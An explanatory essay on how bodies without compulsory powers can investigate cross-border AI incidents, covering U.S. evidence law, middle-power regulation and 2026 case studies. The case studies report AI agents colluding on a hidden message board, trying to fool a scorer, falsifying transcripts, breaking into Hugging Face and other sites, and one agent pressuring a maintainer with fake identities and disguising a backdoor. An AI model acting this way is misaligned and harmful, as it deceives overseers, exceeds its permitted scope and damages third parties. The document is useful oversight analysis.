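# Adjudicating AI incidents and disputed safety claims across borders without the power to compel evidence

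## What a body can and cannot decide when it cannot compel evidence

Adjudication means deciding a disputed question of fact or obligation by a set procedure, after hearing those concerned. Courts, arbitrators, regulators and some commissions of inquiry all do this. A court normally has compulsory process, the legal power to force someone to produce documents, testify or admit inspectors. A subpoena is a familiar example. Many other bodies that people ask to settle disputes lack this power, and even a court's power mostly stops at the national border.

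Borders are a large part of the problem with AI because most of the strongest general-purpose models come from a few companies in the United States and China, known as frontier developers, but are used all over the world. Suppose an AI agent built in California damages a hospital's records in Lisbon. Portuguese investigators can examine the hospital's own computers, but the developer may hold the agent's full logs and the results of the tests it ran before release. The developer's home state, meaning the country whose law and courts have direct authority over it, could demand that material, whereas Portugal would have to ask for it.

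A body that can only request evidence can still decide a good deal. How much it can decide depends on the kind of question, who agreed to let it judge, and which legal powers it lacks.

### Three separate powers

People who ask whether a body "has teeth" usually have three powers in mind at once: compelling evidence, binding the parties, and enforcing the result. Legislatures, treaties and contracts grant these powers separately.

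Under section 1782 of the U.S. Code's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure* (2023), an American district court may order a person in its district to testify or produce documents for a proceeding in another country. The American court does not decide who should win the foreign case.

Private arbitrators are in nearly the opposite position. Luxshare, a Hong Kong company, accused ZF Automotive US, a Michigan parts maker, of fraud in a sale. Their contract sent all disputes to three arbitrators under the rules of a private German institution, so the arbitrators' decision would bind both companies. But Luxshare had to ask an American court for information from ZF and its officers under section 1782, and the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused the request in *ZF Automotive U. S., Inc. v. Luxshare, Ltd* (2022). If the loser in such a case ignores the award, the winner also has to ask a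 court to enforce it.

That last court supplies only the third power. A judge who enforces a foreign arbitration award checks for a short list of possible defects, without retrying the case, and then lets the winner collect.

A finding can be advisory, binding or enforceable. An advisory finding is a published conclusion that nobody is legally obliged to accept. A binding finding legally obliges the parties, whether or not anyone can make them comply. An enforceable finding is a binding one that a court or other authority will carry out against an unwilling party. A body without compulsory process can produce any of these. For a binding finding, it usually needs consent, which is a party's agreement, in advance or for one case, to let the body investigate or judge it. For an enforceable finding, it also needs a court willing to act on the result.

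Consent is also how the body gets most of its evidence. A developer that lets investigators in will normally first agree with them on access terms, which set what they may see, ask and publish. Investigators who are free to draw their own conclusions can still be limited to the files those terms cover.

### Rules that cross borders and officials who cannot

International law treats making a rule differently from enforcing it. The classic authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927. A French steamer had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turks, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch when the steamer reached Constantinople. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that Turkey had broken no rule of international law by applying its criminal law to events outside its territory. It also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's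 territory unless a rule permits it.

So a government may regulate a company without having the power to search its offices. The European Union's AI Act, for example, covers developers outside Europe that put their models on the European market, but European officials cannot search an office in San Francisco without American permission. Only the state itself may use force or legal compulsion on its territory, unless it allows another state to do so by treaty or in a particular case.

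The traditional way to seek evidence abroad is a letter rogatory, a formal request from a court in one country for a court in another to take evidence on its behalf. Under section 1781 of the U.S. Code, the State Department can receive such a letter from a foreign or international tribunal, pass it to the right American court, officer or agency, and return the result. The tribunal may also write to the American court directly. Criminal investigators mostly use mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another for evidence under a treaty. An office in the requesting country drafts and translates the request, its counterpart checks that the request satisfies local law, and a local prosecutor takes it to a judge. The company holding the records may then object.

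That chain accounts for much of the delay, since every office in it has its own queue and can send the request back for correction. The Hague Evidence Convention, the main treaty for civil cases, also lets a state refuse a request that it thinks would prejudice its sovereignty or security, and mutual assistance treaties commonly contain a similar exception. A government that regards advanced models as a security matter could use such an exception to withhold the records an AI investigator most wants. Both routes are also designed for requests from a court or public prosecutor, so an expert panel appointed by a charity has no obvious way to start either one.

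### What American courts will do for a tribunal abroad

Section 1782 is more generous than most countries' law, and it matters here because so many frontier developers are American. The evidence must be "for use in a proceeding in a foreign or international tribunal", and the person who holds it must live in the court's district or be found there. The tribunal or any "interested person", which would normally include a party to the case, can apply. The judge has discretion to refuse, and cannot override a legal privilege, such as the one protecting a client's communications with a lawyer.

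Whether a body can get this help then depends almost entirely on whether it counts as a tribunal. In 2004, in a case between the chip makers Intel and AMD, the U.S. Supreme Court read the term broadly to allow help with administrative and quasi-judicial proceedings as well as court cases. In the ZF case, it limited the term to bodies that exercise governmental authority, conferred by one nation for a "foreign" tribunal or by two or more for an "international" one. The justices reasoned that the statute exists to promote respect and reciprocal help between governments, and that helping private arbitrators would not serve that purpose. They also noted that the statute allows much broader evidence-gathering than the federal act on domestic arbitration, so including private panels would have given those abroad more access to evidence than those in the United States.

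The other half of the case was harder than the German arbitration, the Court admitted, because a state was a party and a treaty offered the procedure. A Russian fund had brought a claim against Lithuania over a failed bank, before a temporary panel provided for in an investment treaty between Russia and Lithuania. The Court still refused, because the panel had its authority from the consent of Lithuania and the fund to arbitrate, and nothing in the treaty showed that the two countries meant to give it governmental power.

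The design of an AI tribunal therefore affects whether it can use section 1782. A panel that developers create by contract cannot, however eminent its members, but a treaty body can if the founding states make clear that they are giving it official power to adjudicate. A foreign regulator that decides cases has a good argument that it qualifies. A government institute that tests models and publishes the results has a weaker one because, although it is governmental, it does not adjudicate.

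Even a qualifying tribunal should expect its request to be contested. The Michigan court issued its order against ZF in August 2021. The Supreme Court suspended the order and then reversed it about ten months after it was issued, so Luxshare spent that time in litigation and lost this route to the evidence. For an AI body with no governmental authority, the important part of section 1782 is that it leaves people in the United States free to give evidence voluntarily to any foreign tribunal, in any manner they choose.

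### Past events and future risks

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or came close to causing it. There is a fact about what happened, even if nobody can find it out. Between May and August 2026, AI agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The department could check its own copies to see how many forms arrived and when. It is harder for outsiders to establish why the agents submitted them, because the explanation probably lies in Anthropic's logs and test set-up. Often, as in this case, the affected party has evidence of the effect while the developer has evidence of the cause.

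A safety claim is a developer's statement that a system's risk is below some level, or that the developer has kept a safety commitment. Whether a developer kept a commitment is again a question about the past, which can be answered from records. A claim about the level of risk is a forecast. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that its safeguards made the risks of its Fable 5 model comparable to those of models already in use. It cited thousands of hours of attempts to break those safeguards by the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests, but Anthropic thought it likely that someone eventually would.

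Full disclosure would narrow the disagreement over that claim but not end it, because two competent reviewers could read every page behind it and still differ. They might weigh undiscovered attacks differently or accept different amounts of risk. Some other disputed safety claims can be checked without a subpoena. For example, Anthropic argued that publicly available models could find the same software flaws that someone had found by bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anyone with the demonstration and an account with a rival company could check that.

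A body that cannot compel evidence does best when the evidence exists outside the developer, either with the victim or in a model that outsiders can test. It struggles most with questions that depend on the developer's own evidence, such as what staff knew before release or how an unreleased model behaves. On those questions, it can report what the supplied records support and name what is missing. Whether it may also draw an adverse inference, treating a party's unexplained silence as a sign that the evidence would hurt that party, is contested and has its own case law.

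### Who holds power over the developers now

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what governments outside the United States and China can do. It defines "AI middle-powers" as jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. The sample covers the European Union and nineteen national jurisdictions, from France and Japan to Kenya and Peru. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official texts, excluding summaries and news reports, and coded individual provisions on risk assessment, evaluation and verification, prohibitions, and serious incident reporting. They recorded a rule as absent only after completing a fixed search, and outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

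Schwab and colleagues found 382 relevant provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. Of these provisions, 22 percent are in binding law. Only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification are in binding law, and only two of those six, one in the EU and one in South Korea, require the company that built a model to evaluate it. In 90 of the 136, the method is or may be self-assessment. Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty in force for a model's provider to report a serious incident.

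Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds, through powers of supervision and fines. Britain's institute, the best known of the others, tests the models that companies choose to submit and has no statutory mandate. Of the 144 public bodies in the dataset, 48 percent hold enforcement powers of some kind, but most of those are ministries and regulators that existed before AI became a policy issue. Only four of the 31 bodies created specifically for AI have such powers, and one of the four exists only in a Kenyan bill.

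These findings call for some caution because the researchers coded what texts require, and practice can be stronger than the text. A Japanese expert told them, for example, that companies read ministry guidance as meaning "obey". The researchers acknowledge that basing their categories partly on the EU's AI Act favours the EU, though this bias should matter less for the question of whether an evaluating body has powers. They counted duties to report serious harm that had already happened, but not duties to report near misses. They also excluded defence and national security law. This omission matters because national security was the ground for the most forceful government action against a frontier developer in 2026.

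The developer's home state took that action. On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of its Fable and Mythos models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world, even Anthropic's own employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company shut off both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying, and that a US official confirmed the letter to reporters. Eighteen days later Commerce withdrew the requirement in a second letter, which Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes.

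Very little of this resembled adjudication. Anthropic said that the first letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow way around Fable's safeguards. The company disputed the reasoning but obeyed. The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Export rules cover the "release" of technology to foreigners, but someone who types a question into a model never receives its code or its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain" for this reason, and a lawsuit filed on 23 June, eleven days after the models were turned off, made the same argument. A home state can get its result first and argue about facts and law afterwards, which no foreign regulator or expert panel can do to an American company.

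But it had no standing system for reviewing models. An executive order of the same month stated that nothing in it authorised "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*). In September, sources told the news site Axios that the administration's framework for advanced models had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that models cause before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) traced the discovery of this gap to a breach at the AI company Hugging Face.

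On 4 October President Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Leading developers had just signed a set of voluntary commitments that Trump described as "morally binding" but that are not legally binding. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reported that Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew what authority the role carried. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reported that the group's vice chair, Scott Kupor, said it was considering how government could independently verify companies' safety claims, perhaps with outside auditors who would report to company boards.

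Later accounts of the group's position on incidents are not quite consistent. The task force told Axios in a statement that reporting and remedying AI security incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relayed the Axios story, noted that the task force specified no way to monitor compliance and no penalty for refusing. Yet on 17 October Clayton still described mandatory reporting as under consideration.

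On paper, the October demand is weaker than the EU's reporting rules, which carry fines. A developer may not see it as weaker, because four months earlier the same government had taken two leading models off the market with a single letter. Japanese ministry guidance also seems to get its force from what the ministry could do next. The task force's recommendations, due in early February 2027, will partly determine whether the American duty gets its own legal basis.

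## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The breach exposed Washington's lack of a process for incident reports. About two weeks after the breach, OpenAI let three outside researchers into its offices to study what the agents had done. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* described their 91-page report as the most comprehensive account of the incident up to then.

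METR, the American nonprofit research organisation that led the investigation, was examining a company in its own country. But as a private body it needed OpenAI's consent for every file and interview, just as a foreign panel would. The case is therefore a good test of what an investigator can obtain by consent alone from a developer that is willing to cooperate.

### What happened in July

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, it had turned off safeguards used in its public products. It intended to isolate every agent from the internet and from the other agents. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs have no solution of the kind the test asks for. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some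 found that they could leave notes for each other in a shared internal service. Agents also reached the internet and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed there. Between 11 and 13 July they got into part of Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories.

Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI says it noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July. Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, but only OpenAI's records could show why hundreds of agents had taken part.

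### What OpenAI agreed to

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work that evening. Four weeks later, they published their findings and the terms of access in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The original plan allowed two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 15 August for two days each time, for a total of six days.

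OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator control of the shared internal service that day, and the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. But nearly everything the team read dated from 7 July or later.

Within those dates the two sides agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI meant to release them
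- what instructions the agents had
- what the agents did, in order
- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the nature of ExploitGym contributed (a question that OpenAI asked to add)

All seven are about the agents and their test, and none covers what OpenAI's staff knew or decided. The agreement also left out how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were. In form, the exercise came closest to a no-blame investigation, which establishes causes to prevent a recurrence and does not assign legal liability. But most of the causes were out of scope, and the result was only advisory.

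METR took no fee, in line with its standing policy, but it accepted free credits for using OpenAI's models and spent roughly $400,000 worth of them on analysis. The credits are a weaker inducement than cash because the team spent them on the investigation itself. But they made the team's speed depend on OpenAI. Between the first visit and the third, OpenAI gave the team a tenfold increase in the amount of text it could process per minute, and without that the team could hardly have got through the material.

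The team could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems. It received about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the message board, which contained over 70,000 messages and files. It spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It could not run the unreleased research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either.

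For the first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection is likely to over-represent agents that attacked and to miss those that only talked. After the team's second draft pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which it had already seen. This time the rule was to include every ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July, by either of the two models involved, whose transcript contained the board's address. This may be the most useful episode in the case for a body that cannot compel evidence, because writing down exactly what was missing gave the developer a reason to produce it. The method depends on the developer caring how the final report will read.

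### What the redaction statement tells a reader

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the team could outline the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It also limited the team to quoting thirty passages of the models' raw reasoning, although the team's confidential version for OpenAI had quoted more than a hundred. The published report paraphrases some of the others and marks them as paraphrases.

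Wijk and colleagues put a "redaction summary statement" on the first page of their report. In it, they write that OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions", except where the report notes otherwise. When OpenAI removed something, the two sides tried to agree on wording to describe the gap. According to one such note, OpenAI removed some context on how the research model was trained and used. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let the team describe it, the team would have had to say so in the statement.

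Readers can conclude from this that the investigators judged that no unmarked deletion would change their answers to the seven questions. This is useful because outsiders could not otherwise tell a lightly edited report from one with its substance removed. But the statement covers only what OpenAI cut from the text, so it gives no assurance about evidence OpenAI never supplied. Nor does it rule out deletions that matter to other questions.

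When the team could not verify a claim, it similarly attributed it to the company, writing, for instance, that "OpenAI stated" that the research model was never intended for production. It did not draw an adverse inference from anything OpenAI withheld. It described what was missing where it could and limited its conclusions accordingly.

### What the agents did

Roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 percent quickly took part. About 95 percent of the attacking agents ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

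Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers to their tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in an unintended way. So they spent most of their joint effort trying to fool this scorer, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how it worked. As far as the team could tell, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to get around.

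According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in July that its agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. OpenAI's August report still describes agents looking for models, datasets and solutions that might help with their tasks. The agents' motive matters for prevention because a company that thinks they wanted the solutions will guard the solutions, which would have done little to stop agents that already had them. This is probably the clearest example of the outside investigators adding something that OpenAI's own account lacked.

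At least 20 percent of the agents in the data showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small tests as far as the team could see. In the cases the team examined, the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer, not the staff. The agents also acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task. Many joined the attack anyway, saying it would help the group.

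### How reliable the findings are

To check whether its transcripts were complete, the team drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. It estimated that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Some transcripts had pieces missing, so the set captured a little over 90 percent of what agents did there. Other investigators who can't compel evidence could use the same check whenever a developer holds two separate records of one event. OpenAI supplied both records, so it could, with effort, have trimmed them to match, but the team noticed no sign of that. Hugging Face's own account also supports the date the attack stopped.

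Agents also communicated outside the main board. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95 percent of their unauthorised messages within the shared service, but the team did not examine this estimate carefully.

Tampering is harder to exclude. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator control over the systems that stored the board, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any way that mattered, because every deletion attempt they saw had failed and the agents had little reason to try. But they could not rule it out, because the transcripts from that last week were out of scope. The end date therefore excluded a later episode and also prevented the team from checking some of the evidence for the period it was allowed to study.

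The three investigators had six days and could read only a tiny part of the transcripts, most of which were extremely long, often millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. Worse, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models under investigation. Wijk told The Indian Express that it was "very credulous" about the reasoning of the agents it was reading. In one case, an agent under investigation had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team asked a second analysis agent to look again, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

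The team found no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but was not confident it would have noticed one. A model from another company would have avoided the conflict of interest, though OpenAI would have had to let a competitor process its confidential transcripts.

The number of messages, the number of agents and the order of events come mostly from records that the team could count and cross-check. Statements about what agents wanted, or how many of them considered tampering, depend much more on the AI readers. For example, the estimate for interest in tampering was 20 percent, but earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50 percent.

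### Investigators who need to be invited back

Wijk and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that their report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident. They wrote that these concerns affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

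The admission makes the report more credible in one way, because it shows readers where to be careful. The counts are probably reliable, but the tone and emphasis may be gentler than the evidence deserved. Readers cannot tell which passages were affected. More honest investigators would not solve the problem, because it comes from an arrangement in which investigators, unlike judges, need the goodwill of the party they investigate to get their next case.

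Critics mostly blamed OpenAI. The Indian Express reported that the company had dictated the terms, limited the inquiry in effect to a single week and allowed the researchers in for only a few days. Some readers online praised the investigators but argued that OpenAI should get no credit for an independent investigation on such terms. They wanted outside investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and they wanted a law to require this if companies would not agree. A similar proposal would create an American AI investigation board with subpoena power.

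Wijk and colleagues, by contrast, called OpenAI's cooperation "an excellent precedent". OpenAI had brought them in while its own staff were still working out what had happened, had given them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and had answered requests during a very busy period. They are right that the alternative in August 2026 was no outside access at all, and the finding on motive suggests that this would have been a loss. The critics are right about scope, as OpenAI's own report shows.

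### What OpenAI reported about itself

OpenAI published a 38-page technical report on the same day. METR's team had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims. The report covers about two months, in less depth, and includes several events that METR's team had no mandate to examine.

According to OpenAI, agents in training runs were leaving each other notes by mid-May. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, and around that time an internal team saw some of this activity. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the improvised board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service. Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and added new restrictions. OpenAI restarted its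 cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board running the next day. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and added that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the agents' communication was.

The decisions of 27 June and 7 July fell within the period the investigators examined, but none of their seven questions covered them. The only explanation of why OpenAI let the tests continue, or why it restarted them two days after finding a serious compromise, comes from the company. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but they were working for OpenAI and did not publish their own report alongside METR's.

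The scope also excluded any attacks on other targets that the agents had organised through the same board. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this until Reuters made it public, according to *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Investigators confined to Hugging Face had no reason to look for those agents, whether or not the agents had any connection with the board.

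The US Senate then took up some of the questions that the agreement had left out. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and the company's response, with answers due by 1 October, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. METR's president testified about the incident before Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September, and METR published the testimony as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). Unlike METR, Senate committees can issue subpoenas, but the voluntary investigation had given the senators a public record before they asked for anything.

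### How the case measures up to METR's own standard

METR had published a description of a proper incident investigation on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to establish what the agents did and why, then trace the behaviour to its origins in training. For that they would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR also suggested a more demanding experiment, removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

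| What METR asked for | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and in what conditions | Answered, with some context on the main model redacted |
| Which safeguards were active | Partly answered; their effectiveness was out of scope |
| How the agents' reasoning developed | Provisional answer |
| Whether agents concealed their actions or colluded | Provisional answer |
| Whether agents would have done worse in other circumstances | Out of scope |
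| How training produced the behaviour | Out of scope |
| Whether the planned remedies would address the cause | Out of scope |
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts | Nearly complete for the main week, by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Not part of the access described |

The investigation gave a good account of what happened but assessed poorly whether it could happen again. METR had acknowledged that a full investigation might take weeks or months, and said that a narrower first inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner. This investigation succeeded as a first inquiry, but a developer would be wrong to present it as a full one.

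The most serious gap in the team's access may be the research model. Locking it away was a reasonable safety measure, but it meant the team had to infer the agents' motives from what the agents wrote while working. Anthropic soon found that this kind of evidence can be misleading.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

The OpenAI incident prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic first described these cases as close to operational failures, because the models had regularly written that they were in a simulation.

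In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts and changed the evidence the models saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the surroundings were real, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst incident, acknowledged more risk of harm but continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. METR's team could not run this experiment on OpenAI's research model, so its account of those agents' motives deserves some of the same doubt.

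One of Anthropic's automated monitors made a mistake similar to GPT-5.6 Sol's. When the company tested it on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated, and it raised no alarm. Investigators who use AI to read AI transcripts should expect this problem whichever company's model they use.

By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents independently. While assembling material for METR, Anthropic found a batch of transcripts that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Preparing for an outside investigation had therefore produced new evidence before METR reported anything.

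Anthropic's terms were more generous than OpenAI's. METR got eight weeks, extendable by mutual agreement, and Anthropic said it intended to allow as much time as METR thought necessary. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with METR's investigators. But in its summary of the agreement, Anthropic did not mention who would make the final decision on redactions, or whether METR could run the models and search the training data. Control over redactions is a real concern because Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of METR's October review of an Anthropic risk report, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). That review predated Anthropic's promise of wider access for evaluators.

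In early October, METR was still investigating the incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. By early November, eight weeks had passed since the announcement. METR published a long study of Anthropic on 5 November, but it was about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* noted that the study was separate from the inquiry into the incidents. By early December, METR had not published a report on the four incidents.

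That isn't enough evidence to fault Anthropic, since the two sides may have extended the work and nobody has reported that Anthropic refused a request. But the comparison with OpenAI is less one-sided than the terms suggest, because OpenAI's narrow agreement led to a detailed public report within four weeks.

### The terms OpenAI offered in November

Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic seems to have helped outside evaluators gain access as much as the August precedent did. After Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators with access like an employee's, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise in September. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other research groups, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements cover the safety of OpenAI's models during training and internal use, but do not include a new inquiry into the July incident.

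*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, sets out Apollo's terms at length. They include a better rule for withheld evidence than METR had in August. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

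On other points, the November terms are more restrictive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that the company would choose which staff Apollo could interview and could withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The publisher's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Transluce may use only the models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI promised METR "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements" without defining them, and acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October.

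## Britain's AI Security Institute and the American models it tested

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the science ministry. It has no statutory mandate, so it gets the models it tests through voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* in The Indian Express. In July 2026, agents running on two American models used the institute's computers to target strangers on the internet, and the institute had to find out why.

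METR had to ask OpenAI for its agents' logs, but the institute already had the logs because it had run the test itself. Running the test also made the institute partly responsible for what happened.

### Three days in July

The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent tries to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data. It tested seven models over 122 runs. To measure the most the models could do, it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

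On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff checked the agent's activity and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real program on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They ended every run within an hour of the alert, three days after agents had begun acting against outsiders.

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most were part of a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. It used several invented identities to pressure the program's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and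 the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

The agent had picked its targets by mistake. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), it searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found a project whose name matched a keyword from the range's theme. That led it to a second developer. Neither developer was connected to the institute.

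Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The institute did not present these figures as a comparison between the companies, and The Hacker News pointed out that the institute's report did not establish that the two models were tested under matching conditions.

### The faults the institute admitted

The institute wrote that its own design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt had led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to exceed its permitted scope to solve the task. The institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. No one was watching the runs live, and the alert came from general security monitoring. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and it conceded that it had not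 reconsidered that decision quickly enough as models improved.

The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. If the worst agent believed the maintainer was a character in the exercise, its main failure was a factual mistake that better instructions might have prevented. The failure was more serious if it knew the maintainer was a real person.

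In August, the institute could not say. The agent's written reasoning supported both answers. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes the agent ruling out one form of attack early on because of the harm to real people, then going back and forth about whether it was in a simulation. It eventually concluded that it was on the real GitHub and that "the consequences are genuine", and it carried on.

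### Running the incident again

The institute's researchers recreated the incident and changed what the model had been told. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and results, which the institute first published on 23 October.

An agent that works for many hours runs out of room for the record of its work, so software periodically replaces the older part with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code. It used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and surroundings, which the researchers replaced with neutral terms. They also added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet.

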